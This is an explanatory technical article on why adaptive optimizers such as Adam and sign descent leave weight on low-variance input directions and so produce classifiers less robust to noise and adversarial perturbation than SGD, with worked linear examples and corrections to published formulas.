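# Adaptive optimizers and reliance on low-variance input directions

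## Optimizers, low-variance directions and how robustness is measured

An optimizer is the rule for changing a neural network's weights during training to reduce its errors on the training data. Two optimizers can produce networks with similar accuracy on ordinary test data but very different accuracy when the test inputs are slightly disturbed. In *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) trained the same image classifier on Imagenette, a ten-class collection of photographs, with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer in common use, and with Adam, a popular later one. The SGD networks classified 89.4% of the clean test photographs correctly and the Adam networks 89.8%. When random noise of variance 0.05 was added to every pixel value, accuracy fell to 67.2% for SGD and 29.1%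 for Adam. *Training Neural Networks with Optimal Double-Bayesian Learning* (2026) also found lower error for SGD than for Adam on noisy test data, with a gap that mostly widened as the noise grew.

Ma and colleagues trace the gap to parts of the input that hardly matter for the training task. Photographs vary a lot in their broad patches of light and dark but very little in fine checkerboard texture. A network can reach a low training error with almost any weight on that texture, so ordinary training barely constrains the weight, and its final value has little effect until the input contains noise. On this account, Adam and its relatives leave larger weights on the texture than SGD does. The mechanism is easiest to examine in linear models, where one can work it out by hand.

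### How each optimizer moves a weight

The loss is a single number that measures a model's errors on its training examples. Its gradient g holds one entry per weight: the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. SGD computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples and moves every weight against it:

w ← w − η g

Here η is the learning rate, a small positive number. Gradient descent (GD) is the same rule with the gradient of the full dataset. Momentum adds a decaying sum m of past gradients:

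m ← β m + g, then w ← w − η m

With momentum β = 0.9, a constant gradient builds up to a step ten times as large as SGD's, while gradients that keep changing sign largely cancel.

RMSprop instead keeps a running average v of each weight's squared gradient and divides by its square root:

v ← β₂ v + (1 − β₂) g², then w ← w − η g / (√v + ε)

All operations act on each weight separately, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In PyTorch's *RMSprop*, the software library's implementation, the defaults are 0.99 for β₂ (which PyTorch writes as α) and 10⁻⁸ for ε; Ma and colleagues kept both. Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, puts averaged gradients on top and averaged squares below:

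m ← β₁ m + (1 − β₁) g, and v as in RMSprop, then w ← w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero. At step t, m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ). The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. The adaptive methods are RMSprop, Adam and the older AdaGrad, which sums squared gradients instead of averaging them as RMSprop does.

Running averages make these methods hard to analyse, because every step depends on the whole history of training. Setting β₁ = β₂ = 0 and ε = 0 in Adam removes that history. Then m = g and v = g², so the quotient is g/|g|, which is +1 or −1:

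w ← w − η sign(g)

This is sign descent (signGD in the papers). Both averages have to go: as *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) points out, dropping only the average in the denominator leaves m/|g|, which in general is not the sign of m. (Ma and colleagues attach β to the new gradient and 1 − β to the old average, so in their notation the memory-free case is β₁ = β₂ = 1.)

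Suppose a model has two weights whose gradients stay at 1 and 0.001, and the learning rate is 0.01. The steps are then as follows.

| Method | Step, gradient 1 | Step, gradient 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Momentum (β = 0.9), after many steps | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| RMSprop, after many steps | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Adam | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sign descent | 0.01 | 0.01 |

SGD and momentum preserve the 1,000 to 1 ratio between the gradients, while the adaptive methods remove it. Kingma and Ba list this among Adam's merits: multiplying any one weight's gradient by a constant leaves the update unchanged, because the constant appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. RMSprop's first step is ten times larger than the table's entry for both weights, because v starts at zero and PyTorch applies no correction.

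Real gradients fluctuate from batch to batch, and then the equalizing is only partial. Balles and Hennig (2017), in *Dissecting Adam*, rewrote Adam's quotient, ignoring ε, as

m/√v = sign(m) × 1/√(1 + r), with r = (v − m²)/m²

The ratio r estimates the variance of the gradient relative to its squared mean. When the gradient is steady, r is near 0 and Adam takes a full step. If the gradient of 0.001 is only an average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across batches, then r is 10,000 and Adam's typical net step falls a hundredfold to about 0.0001, which is still ten times the SGD step. Sign descent gives a similar result. If the noise is Gaussian, the batch gradient has the correct sign about 50.4% of the time, so steps of ±0.01 almost cancel and leave a net drift of roughly 0.00008 per step.

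This agreement fails when the noise is lopsided. A weight with gradient +1 on four batches and −4 on the fifth has an average gradient of zero, yet sign descent moves it three steps in one direction. RMSprop leaves it almost where it started, because it divides all five gradients by nearly the same number. Geoffrey Hinton gave this as the reason for the running average in a lecture whose transcript is on Amara. He presented RMSprop as a small-batch version of rprop, an older method that used only the gradient's sign.

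Several results support using sign descent as a stand-in for Adam. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) replaced Adam's separate noise factor for each weight with one average factor for all weights. This turns Adam into sign descent with momentum, and it performed very similarly. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, proved theorems about sign descent on a small two-layer network and saw Adam behave much the same way in their experiments. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) extends an analysis of sign descent to RMSprop and Adam, but only heuristically. The argument replaces v with the settled variance of the gradient noise. For Adam, it also requires that the time over which momentum averages be well separated from the time a weight takes to settle.

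Sign descent approximates Adam least well late in training. *Towards Understanding Adam Convergence on Highly Degenerate Polynomials* (2026) notes that sign descent with a constant learning rate cannot converge, because its steps never shrink. It also observes that once gradients become tiny, ε dominates the denominator of Adam's update and Adam turns into ordinary momentum. Ma and colleagues concede that sign-based methods generally do poorly at training deep networks. Sign descent is therefore a reasonable guide to which weights Adam moves, but a poor guide to their exact final values.

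Even in these simplified forms, the adaptive methods scale each weight separately, so their behaviour depends on the axes used to write the problem. GD's solution, by contrast, rotates with the data about the origin, provided the starting weights rotate too. When DePavia and colleagues rotated a two-dimensional classification problem by less than six degrees, the curved boundary that Adam and sign descent had learned between the classes became a straight line, which fitted the problem worse than GD's straight line did. Balles and Hennig found a related effect on learning speed. On quadratic losses with a few steep directions and many nearly flat ones, sign steps were clearly faster than SGD when those directions lined up with the weights' axes, but only about as fast after a random rotation. In images the axes are pixels, and the directions in which images barely vary are mixtures of many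 pixels.

### Variance along a direction

If u is a vector of length 1 in input space, the number u·x (multiply matching coordinates and add) is the position of input x along u, and its variance over the dataset measures how much the data vary in that direction. This variance equals uᵀΣu, where Σ is the covariance matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the average of xᵢxⱼ after subtracting each coordinate's mean. The eigen-directions of Σ are the directions that multiplication by Σ only rescales, so that Σu = λu. They can be chosen perpendicular to one another, and the eigenvalue λ is the variance along each.

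If two pixels always have the same value z, with mean 0 and variance 1, every entry of their covariance matrix Σ is 1. The variance is 2 along (1, 1)/√2 and 0 along (1, −1)/√2. Each pixel has variance 1, so inspecting the pixels one at a time doesn't reveal the direction with zero variance.

A linear model on these inputs computes w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = (w₁ + w₂)z. The weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (101, −99) all output 2z on every training input, so they have the same training loss. In general, adding any amount of weight along a direction where the inputs are always zero changes no training output. Such a direction is an unused direction. (Analyses usually subtract the mean from the data first. Otherwise a fixed non-zero value along the direction would add a constant to every output, which the model's intercept could cancel.)

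Directions with small but non-zero variance are a softer case. If the correct outputs come from a true weight vector w\*, and the loss is half the squared error, then the average loss is

½ Σᵢ λᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ\*)²

where wᵢ is the weight's component along eigen-direction i. A weight error of 1 costs 0.5 where the variance is 1 and 0.0005 where it is 0.001. GD multiplies the error along each eigen-direction by 1 − ηλᵢ at every step. With η = 0.1, a thousand steps wipe out the error where λ = 1 and leave 90% of it where λ = 0.001. Where λ = 0, the weight stays at its starting value forever.

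### The span of the data and the shortest exact fit

For a linear model with weights w, the gradient of half the squared error on one example with input x and correct output y is (w·x − y)x, a multiple of the input. The gradient on any batch is then a weighted sum of training inputs, and the set of all such sums is the span of the data. GD and SGD, with or without momentum, only add multiples of these gradients to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they therefore stay in the span, and the weight in every unused direction stays zero.

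With one training example, whose input is (2, 1) and correct output is 5, GD starting from zero moves the weights along (2, 1). With a small enough learning rate, it approaches w = (2, 1), which fits the example because 2×2 + 1×1 = 5. The weights (2.5, 0), (3, −1) and (0, 5) also fit exactly, but their lengths are 2.5, 3.16 and 5, compared with 2.24 for (2, 1). The weights (2, 1) are the minimum-norm solution, meaning the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean length. Sign descent would move both weights equally and stop near (1.67, 1.67), which has length 2.36 and lies outside the span of the input.

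If GD starts from zero and fits the data exactly, it ends at the shortest exact fit. The span of the training inputs contains only one exact fit, because two would differ by a vector that lies in the span and is perpendicular to every training input, and only the zero vector does both. Any other exact fit equals this one plus a part perpendicular to the span, which by Pythagoras can only add length. This argument depends on starting from zero. Practitioners start neural networks from random weights, and GD keeps any part of the initial weights that is perpendicular to the span.

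### Frequencies in images

The discrete cosine transform rewrites a signal as a sum of cosine waves. For a row of d pixel values x₀ to x_{d−1}, the amount of wave number k is

x̃ₖ = √(αₖ/d) Σⱼ xⱼ cos[π(j + ½)k/d]

with αₖ equal to 1 for k = 0 and 2 otherwise. With three pixels the waves are (1, 1, 1)/√3, which measures overall brightness, (1, 0, −1)/√2, which measures a slope from left to right, and (1, −2, 1)/√6, which measures a rapid alternation. These three arrows have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular, so the transform amounts to rotating the pixel axes (with a mirror flip, which changes no lengths or angles). The row (3, 2, 1) becomes about (3.46, 1.41, 0). Its energy, the sum of its squares, is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14 before and 12 + 2 + 0 = 14 after.

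A linear model can be written in either pixel or frequency coordinates. If w̃ and x̃ are the transforms of w and x, then w̃·x̃ = w·x for every input x, and w̃ has the same Euclidean norm as w. One can therefore train a model on pixels and then compute how much weight it puts on each frequency.

Photographs need the two-dimensional version of the transform, which runs along both rows and columns. Its highest frequencies look like fine checkerboards. Neighbouring pixels in a natural image tend to be similar, so high-frequency components are weak. Ma and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which the strength of a component falls roughly as 1/f², so a component at ten times the frequency has about a hundredth of the strength. They found the same concentration at low frequencies in several standard image datasets.

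High frequencies in natural images are thus low-variance directions. For their linear analysis, Ma and colleagues assume that different frequencies are uncorrelated, which makes each frequency an eigenvector of the data covariance, and that some frequencies have exactly zero variance. In real photographs, those frequencies have small but nonzero variance, and they may still carry information about the class. Whether they matter can be tested by removing them from the training images and measuring accuracy on the original test set. When Ma and colleagues removed more than half of the components, accuracy largely held up.

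### Noise, attacks and the length of the weight vector

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to every pixel value, with mean zero and a stated variance. The variance of 0.05 in the Imagenette comparison means a standard deviation of 0.22. Attack sizes such as 1/255 in the same experiments suggest that pixel values run from 0 to 1, in which case this noise is large. Rotating the axes does not change the noise's statistics, so it has the same variance at every frequency. The image's variance falls steeply as frequency rises, so noise that is small relative to the low-frequency content can be much larger than the high-frequency content.

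An adversarial attack searches for the change to a particular input that most harms the model's prediction, within a budget e. An L2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the change, while an L-infinity budget limits the change to each coordinate. In an image with 10,000 pixel values, altering every value by 1/255 uses an L-infinity budget of 1/255 and produces a change of Euclidean length 0.39. An L2 budget of 0.39 would also allow an attack to change a single value by 0.39.

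Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after a perturbation of stated type and size. The type of perturbation matters. On Imagenette, SGD's lead over Adam was 38 percentage points under noise of variance 0.05 and about 5 under an L2 attack of size 0.5. Robust accuracy measured with attacks is an upper bound, because an attack may miss a perturbation that would cause an error. Ma and colleagues used an ensemble of attacks from Croce and Hein (2020), which reduces the risk that one weak attack overstates a model's robustness.

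For a linear model the effect of an attack has an exact formula. Changing x by δ changes the output by w·δ, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most the length of w times the length of δ. Under an L2 budget e, the largest possible output change is therefore

e × ‖w‖, with ‖w‖ the Euclidean length of w

and the change that achieves it points along w itself. With e = 0.1, the weights (2, 1) allow a change of 0.224 and the weights (1.67, 1.67) allow 0.236, although both fit their training example exactly. Ma and colleagues derive the corresponding loss: a model with zero ordinary error has a worst-case squared-error loss of ½e²‖w‖², so the minimum-norm solution is the most robust of all exact fits. The same length governs random noise, since Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ gives the output a standard deviation of σ‖w‖. An L-infinity budget leads to a different measure, e times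 the sum of the absolute weights.

Small weights on unused input directions add up. If the task requires a weight vector of length 1 and the model also puts a weight of 0.05 on each of 10,000 unused directions, the squared length is 1 + 10,000 × 0.0025 = 26. The model is then about five times as sensitive to noise and to L2 attacks as it needs to be, but its training loss and clean test accuracy don't show this.

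A linear classifier uses only the sign of w·x, so the length of w alone does not determine its robustness. Doubling every weight doubles both the effect of an attack and the output that the attack has to overturn, so no answer changes. Robustness depends on the tolerance, the smallest input change that flips the answer, which in the L2 norm equals |w·x| / ‖w‖. Adding weight in a direction that clean inputs do not use increases ‖w‖ without changing w·x on any clean input, so it lowers the tolerance of all of them.

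## A counterexample where adaptive methods spread weight over useless features

*The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs et al., 2017) constructs a small classification problem on which GD labels every new example correctly, while the adaptive methods label every new example positive. Both fit the training data exactly. The problem has more features than examples, so infinitely many weight vectors fit the data, and the optimizer determines which one training reaches.

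### The classification problem

Every example has a label y, which is +1 with some probability p above one half and −1 otherwise. Its first feature equals the label, and its second and third features are always 1. After these come private features, which are 1 for that example and 0 for every other. A positive example has one private feature and a negative example has five. With two positive examples and one negative, the data look like this:

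| Example | Label | Feature 1 | Features 2 and 3 | Private to example 1 | Private to example 2 | Private to example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | +1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

A classifier needs only the first feature. The constant features carry no information, and a private feature is useless outside the training set because each new example has its own private features. Wilson and colleagues defend the design as an exaggeration of a common pattern in real data, where a few frequent features together predict well and many rare features look predictive only because the training set is small.

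The model is linear, and its predicted class is the sign of w·x. Training minimizes half the sum of squared errors, ½‖Xw − y‖², where each row of X is one training example and y is now the vector of labels.

### Where the adaptive methods end up

Entry j of Xᵀy is the sum, over the training examples, of feature j times the label. It is positive if the feature tends to occur with positive labels. Let s = sign(Xᵀy), with the sign taken entry by entry. Wilson and colleagues proved that if Xs = cy for some number c, then AdaGrad, RMSprop and Adam, started at zero, converge to w = s/c, the multiple of s that fits the data.

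The proof goes by induction. Suppose the weights so far have always been a number λ times s, as they are at the start with λ = 0. Then Xw = λcy, and the gradient is

Xᵀ(Xw − y) = (λc − 1) Xᵀy

Every gradient up to this point is therefore some number times the same vector Xᵀy. An adaptive method divides feature j's gradient by the square root of a weighted sum of that feature's past squared gradients. This root equals |(Xᵀy)ⱼ| times a number ν that is the same for all features. The size of (Xᵀy)ⱼ cancels and only its sign is left, so the step is

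−η (λc − 1)/ν × sⱼ

and the new weights are again a multiple of s. Momentum only adds earlier steps, which are multiples of s too. On the line w = λs the loss with n examples is ½n(λc − 1)², which reaches zero only at λ = 1/c.

This argument uses gradients of the full dataset. With small batches, a private feature has a non-zero gradient only when its example is in the batch, so the cancellation is no longer exact. The argument also leaves out ε and counts 0/0 as 0 for features whose entry in Xᵀy is zero. It shows which line the weights move along, but not that they settle at 1/c. RMSprop with a constant learning rate can keep oscillating around that point.

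In the classification problem the condition holds with c = 4, provided that positive examples outnumber negative ones. The entries of s are then +1 for the first three features, +1 for the private features of positive examples and −1 for those of negative examples. For a positive training example,

x·s = 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4

and for a negative one,

x·s = −1 + 1 + 1 − 5 = −4

Positive examples have one private feature and negative examples have five so that these sums have equal magnitude and the same sign as the labels. The two constant features add 2 to every output, and the private features offset this. If most examples are negative, the weights on the constant features change sign, the sums become 0 for positive examples and −8 for negative ones, and the lemma no longer applies. With p = 0.6 and 100 examples, positives are in the majority about 97% of the time.

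The adaptive methods therefore end with a weight of exactly ¼ or −¼ on every feature that occurs in the training set. On a new example only the first three weights matter, since the private features of the new example have weight zero. The output is

(y + 1 + 1)/4

which is 0.75 for a positive example and 0.25 for a negative one. Both are above zero, so the classifier labels everything positive. Its error rate on new data equals the share of negatives, 1 − p, and this comes as close to one half as one likes when p approaches one half.

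Wilson and colleagues also give a version in which training and test examples are independent draws from one fixed pool of N examples. This addresses the objection that the test examples above come from outside the training distribution because their private features never occurred in training. If N is large compared with n², where n is the number of training examples, the training set probably contains no repeats and a test example is probably new. They bound GD's error by n²/2N, which is 0.5% for 100 training examples and a pool of a million, while the adaptive error stays close to 1 − p.

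### What GD finds on the same data

GD started at zero stays in the span of the data and ends at the minimum-norm solution, which has the form w = Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ. By symmetry all positive examples share one coefficient α₊ and all negative examples share another, α₋. To find them one needs the products between training examples: a positive example gives 4 with itself, a negative one gives 8 with itself, two different examples of the same class give 3, and two examples of opposite classes give 1. With n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples, fitting the labels exactly requires

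(3n₊ + 1)α₊ + n₋α₋ = 1

n₊α₊ + (3n₋ + 5)α₋ = −1

and the solution is

α₊ = (4n₋ + 5)/D, α₋ = −(4n₊ + 1)/D, with D = 8n₊n₋ + 15n₊ + 3n₋ + 5

These are the corrected values from Khoury (2020), *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*. The original paper by Wilson and colleagues has 3 instead of 5 in the second equation and omits the minus sign of α₋. Because of these errors, they required n₊ > n₋/3 for perfect classification. With the correct coefficients, GD classifies every new example correctly if the training set contains at least one example of each class.

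For 60 positive and 40 negative examples, the two solutions compare as follows.

| Feature | Entry of Xᵀy | GD weight | Adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 (the label) | 100 | 0.966 | 0.25 |
| Each constant feature | 20 | 0.013 | 0.25 |
| Each of 60 private features of positives | 1 | 0.008 | 0.25 |
| Each of 200 private features of negatives | −1 | −0.012 | −0.25 |

GD's outputs on new examples are 0.992 and −0.940. The reason for the difference is in the second column. GD's first step is proportional to Xᵀy, so the label feature's weight moves a hundred times as far as a private feature's and fits most of the error before the private weights have moved much. The adaptive methods move all the weights equally. Over these 100 examples, the label feature has a variance of 0.96 and each private feature has a variance of 0.0099. The private features are therefore low-variance directions,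 and the adaptive methods give each of them as much weight as the label feature.

Equal weights can also help. Agarwal, Anil and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling Adaptive Gradient Methods from Learning Rates*, built a problem in which AdaGrad does better than SGD. Each input has a single 1 in one of d positions, the label is always +1, and the training set has at most d examples. The loss is the hinge loss, which is zero once the output for a positive example reaches 1. AdaGrad raises a position's weight to 1 the first time that position occurs. SGD uses a learning rate that decays as 1/√t, so by the middle of the pass its steps are of order 1/√d, and positions that turn up late get almost no weight. SGD needs on the order of √d times as many steps to catch up. Treating rare and frequent features alike helps here because the rare features are the informative ones. Agarwal and colleagues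 conclude that such constructions are good for intuition, but that one shouldn't generalize from them about which optimizer to prefer.

### Network experiments, and the effect of tuning

Wilson and colleagues then ran experiments on four tasks, which were classifying the small photographs in CIFAR-10, predicting the next character of *War and Peace*, and parsing English sentences in two ways. They compared SGD, with and without momentum, against AdaGrad, RMSprop and Adam, tuned the initial learning rate and its decay for each, and ran everything five times. On CIFAR-10, SGD had a test error of 7.65% and RMSprop, the best adaptive method, 9.60%. The other gaps were small. On *War and Peace* the test loss was 1.212 for SGD and 1.214 for RMSprop, and in one of the parsing tasks Adam's best score was 91.11 against SGD's 91.24. The adaptive methods often made faster progress early on, then stopped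 improving on held-out data while their training loss kept falling.

For a while this paper was the standard citation for the belief that adaptive methods generalize worse, but later work has cast doubt on it. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated the experiments, the CIFAR-10 result was almost the same, with an error of 7.76% for SGD and 9.67% for RMSprop. On *War and Peace* the order reversed, with Adam reaching the lowest validation loss, 1.213, compared with 1.230 for SGD. In one parsing task, SGD and RMSprop sometimes failed to converge at the learning rates that the original paper had reported as best. The other parsing experiment ran out of memory before it finished. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that changes in software versions caused some of these discrepancies, which suggests that small comparisons of optimizers are fragile.

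Their main experiment separates the length of an optimizer's updates from their direction. At every training step, they computed the updates of two optimizers and, in each layer, combined the length of one with the direction of the other. They trained a 50-layer image classifier on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, for all nine pairs. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

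| Length of step from | Direction from SGD | Direction from Adam | Direction from AdaGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 75.4 | 72.8 | 73.7 |
| Adam | 74.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |
| AdaGrad | 65.0 | 65.1 | 65.3 |

AdaGrad's ten-point deficit comes mostly from step length, since its directions reach 73.7% with SGD's step lengths. Agarwal and colleagues' main conclusion from this is that an optimizer's implicit step-size schedule matters more than anything else about it. But step length didn't cause Adam's 2.4-point gap to SGD in this setup, because Adam's directions gave 72.8% with SGD's step lengths and 73.0% with their own. Nobody retuned the mixed optimizers, and tuning could easily change a gap of this size. On English–French translation, both adaptive methods beat SGD.

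Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, make the more basic objection that some optimizers contain others as special cases. For example, a very large ε turns Adam into SGD with momentum, so with enough tuning Adam can never do worse than momentum. They ran the CIFAR-10 code that Wilson and colleagues had released and reproduced the original result with the original tuning grid. When they also tuned the momentum setting and ε, all four optimizers they compared reached nearly the same test error. In their own setup, tuning the learning-rate schedule was already enough to remove the gap. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020) reports a similar result from a larger comparison, in which fifteen optimizers generally performed alike on eight problems and often swapped places in the ranking.

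The objection about ε also applies to the linear problem, because the lemma ignores ε, as Choi and colleagues point out. In the example with 100 training points, the gradients start at 100, 20 and 1, so the usual ε of 10⁻⁸ has almost no effect, but an ε in the thousands would bring Adam close to GD's solution. The best ImageNet run of Choi and colleagues used an ε of 9,475 in Nadam, a variant of Adam. At that value the optimizer is barely adaptive, so tuned Adam may catch up partly because it turns into momentum, which fits the lemma quite well.

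The replies refute the idea that adaptive methods must lose clean accuracy on real tasks. Their comparisons measured only clean performance, so they don't show how adaptive methods perform on perturbed inputs.

### Tolerance to perturbations

Khoury used the same construction to calculate how large a perturbation each solution withstands. This tolerance is |w·x| divided by the Euclidean length of w for L2 perturbations, and by the sum of the absolute weights for L-infinity perturbations.

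The adaptive solution has 3 + n₊ + 5n₋ non-zero weights, all of size ¼. With 60 positive and 40 negative examples that makes 263 weights. Their Euclidean length is √263/4 = 4.05 and their absolute sum is 263/4 = 65.75. The output on a new positive example is ¾, so the tolerances are

L2: 3/√263 = 0.185

L-infinity: 3/263 = 0.011

There is nothing to compute for new negative examples, since the classifier gets them wrong without any perturbation.

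The L-infinity value agrees with Khoury's theorem, but the L2 value does not. The theorem gives

√(9n₊ + 1125n₋ + 27) / (25n₋ + n₊ + 3)

which comes to √45567/1063 = 0.20 for the same numbers. The theorem is wrong here, and the slip is easy to locate in the proof. Khoury uses a single variable for the shift that the five private features of a negative example have in common. When minimizing the length of the perturbation, the proof counts the square of this shift once, which makes shifting those features look five times cheaper than it is. When adding up the final length, it counts the square five times, as it should. The result is a perturbation that does reach the decision boundary but isn't the shortest one. Shifting all 263 features by 3/263, each against the sign of its weight, also reaches the boundary, and the length of that change is only 0.185. For this mix of classes the printed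 formula is 8 to 9% too high. The error leaves the qualitative conclusion alone, because both expressions shrink at the same rate as the training set grows.

GD's solution has a Euclidean length of 0.983, and the absolute values of its weights sum to 3.86. Dividing the outputs 0.992 and 0.940 by these norms gives L2 tolerances of 1.01 for positive examples and 0.96 for negative ones, and L-infinity tolerances of 0.26 and 0.24. All four match Khoury's formulas. GD's classifier tolerates L2 perturbations more than five times as large as the adaptive one does, and L-infinity perturbations more than twenty times as large.

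Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.185 on every feature would also flip the adaptive classifier's answer on about 16% of new positive examples. The same noise would almost never flip the answer of GD's classifier, because that would take a draw more than five standard deviations from the mean.

More data makes the comparison worse for the adaptive methods. The table keeps 60% of the examples positive.

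| Training examples | Adaptive, L2 | Adaptive, L-infinity | GD, L2 (positive / negative) | GD, L-infinity (positive / negative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 1.07 / 0.67 | 0.31 / 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.185 | 0.011 | 1.01 / 0.96 | 0.26 / 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.059 | 0.0012 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.00012 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.25 / 0.25 |

Each additional positive example adds one weight of size ¼ to the adaptive solution, and each negative example adds five. The output on a new positive example stays at ¾. A hundred times as much data therefore reduces the L2 tolerance by a factor of about ten and the L-infinity tolerance by about a hundred.

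GD's solution gains private weights at the same rate, but each of them shrinks roughly as 1/n. The sum of their squares goes to zero, so the solution's Euclidean length approaches 1, the weight on the label feature. Their absolute values, however, sum to ½ for the positive examples and 2½ for the negative examples in the limit. Adding the label weight gives 4, so GD's L-infinity tolerance levels off at ¼, whereas a classifier using only the label feature would have a tolerance of 1.

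Khoury found the L-infinity result surprising at first. The adaptive solution spreads small weights over 263 features, which makes the sum of the absolute weights large, so the small weights don't protect against perturbations that are small in every coordinate. Its largest weight is as small as an exact fit allows, because a positive example has only four non-zero features, each equal to 1, and their weights must sum to 1.

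GD isn't optimal either. The weight vector (1, 0, 0, …), which uses only the feature equal to the label, has a tolerance of 1 in both norms on both classes. GD started at zero can't reach this vector because it lies outside the span of the training data. GD's solution is slightly shorter, with length 0.983 rather than 1, and has the largest possible L2 tolerance on the training examples, 1.02. New examples lack the private features that contributed to the fit, so the tolerance for negative ones drops to 0.96. The shortest exact fit is therefore the most robust on the training inputs, but it can lose some of that robustness on new inputs when it relies partly on private features.

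In Khoury's experiments on neural networks, the ranking of optimizers under ordinary training was more mixed than this counterexample would suggest, and the optimizers differed less under adversarial training.

### Clean accuracy in the construction

In this construction, with 60% positive examples, the adaptive classifier is right on 60% of new clean inputs and GD's classifier is right on all of them. The SGD and Adam networks on Imagenette, by contrast, had the same clean accuracy and differed only under noise. The construction can't explain that difference, because its adaptive classifier fails to learn the rule. The adaptive tolerance of 0.185 also applies only to positive examples, which the classifier gets right because it labels every input positive.

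The clean errors come from the constant features, while the fragility comes from the private ones and remains when the constant features are removed. Suppose we drop the two constant features and give every example, positive or negative, exactly one private feature. Then x·s = 2y for every training example, so the lemma applies with c = 2, and every weight is ½ or −½. The output on a new example is y/2, which has the correct sign for both classes. With n training examples, the L2 tolerance is 1/√(n + 1) for the adaptive solution and √(n/(n + 1)) for GD, or 0.0995 and 0.995 when n = 100. Both classifiers are now perfect on clean inputs, but GD's withstands a perturbation ten times as large.

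Even in this version, the weight is on features that are each non-zero in only one training example. Photographs differ because they all contain at least a little of the same high frequencies.

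## A three-frequency regression where sign descent leaves weight on an unused frequency

Ma and colleagues imitate the weak high frequencies of photographs with a regression problem in which one frequency is absent from every input, so the training loss doesn't depend on the weight at that frequency. GD leaves that weight at its starting value, while sign descent moves it a long way and never moves it back. Both methods end with almost no error on clean inputs.

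### The data and the exact fits

Each input is a row of three pixels, called left, middle and right. As before, each row is a sum of three waves, which are brightness (1, 1, 1)/√3, slope (1, 0, −1)/√2 and alternation (1, −2, 1)/√6. Ma and colleagues draw the amount of each wave independently from a Gaussian with mean zero. In their worked example, the variances are 0.01 for brightness, 0.0025 for slope and 0 for alternation, which imitates how energy in natural images falls as frequency rises.

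Zero alternation means left − 2 × middle + right = 0, so the middle pixel is always the average of its two neighbours, and all inputs lie in a plane in the three-dimensional space of pixel values.

The correct output is 5 times the amount of brightness plus 10 times the amount of slope, without any noise. The model is linear and has one weight per pixel. In frequency coordinates it has a brightness weight w₀, a slope weight w₁ and an alternation weight w₂. Ma and colleagues work with the average loss over the whole distribution of inputs, which is

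½ [0.01 (w₀ − 5)² + 0.0025 (w₁ − 10)²]

The alternation weight does not appear in it. Every weight vector (5, 10, w₂) is therefore an exact fit, whatever the value of w₂.

### The worst-case loss

Under an L2 budget e, an exact fit has a worst-case loss of ½e²‖w‖², as before. The most robust exact fit is therefore (5, 10, 0), with a squared length of 125. A nonzero w₂ adds w₂² to the squared length.

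For weights that do not fit exactly, let Z = x·(w − w\*) be the error on the clean input x, with w\* for the true weights. It is Gaussian with mean zero, and its variance is

S = 0.01 (w₀ − 5)² + 0.0025 (w₁ − 10)²

The most harmful attack pushes the output by e‖w‖ further in the direction of the existing error, which gives a loss of ½(|Z| + e‖w‖)². The average of |Z| is √(2/π) times the standard deviation √S, so the average worst-case loss is

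½S + e √(2/π) √S ‖w‖ + ½ e² ‖w‖²

The middle term of Equation 11 in the paper should have √S instead of S. The error comes from the appendix, where Ma and colleagues correctly write the mean of |Z| as the standard deviation times √(2/π) but then substitute the variance for the standard deviation. Their result for exact fits still holds because S is zero there.

The square root does affect whether an exact fit is the best model. With √S, even a small departure from the exact fit adds a penalty proportional to its size. In the worked example, (5, 10, 0) then has the lowest worst-case loss of all weight vectors for budgets up to about 0.043. With S, small departures would add almost no penalty, and a slightly shortened weight vector would have a lower worst-case loss than every exact fit at any budget.

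At large budgets the exact fits are poor models under either formula. The paper's simulation uses e = √2, about 13 times the typical length of an input. At that budget (5, 10, 0) has a worst-case loss of 125, while a model with all weights at zero has 0.25. This choice of e is convenient because it makes an exact fit's worst-case loss equal to its squared weight length. It doesn't affect the comparison of two exact fits, since e² cancels in the ratio of their losses.

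### What GD does

The gradient's entries along the three waves are 0.01 (w₀ − 5), 0.0025 (w₁ − 10) and 0. GD's path does not depend on the choice of axes, so these entries also describe training on pixels.

Ma and colleagues start at (0.01, −0.01, 0.02) with a learning rate of 0.01. Each gradient descent (GD) step multiplies the brightness error by 0.9999 and the slope error by 0.999975, giving time constants of 10,000 and 40,000 steps. Reducing the slope error from 10 to 0.01 takes about 276,000 steps. The alternation weight has zero gradient and stays at 0.02, so GD ends at (5, 10, 0.02).

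GD is this slow mainly because it shares a learning rate with the other methods. It is stable on this problem for any learning rate below 200, and with a rate of 50 it would make the same progress in about 52 steps and still end at (5, 10, 0.02).

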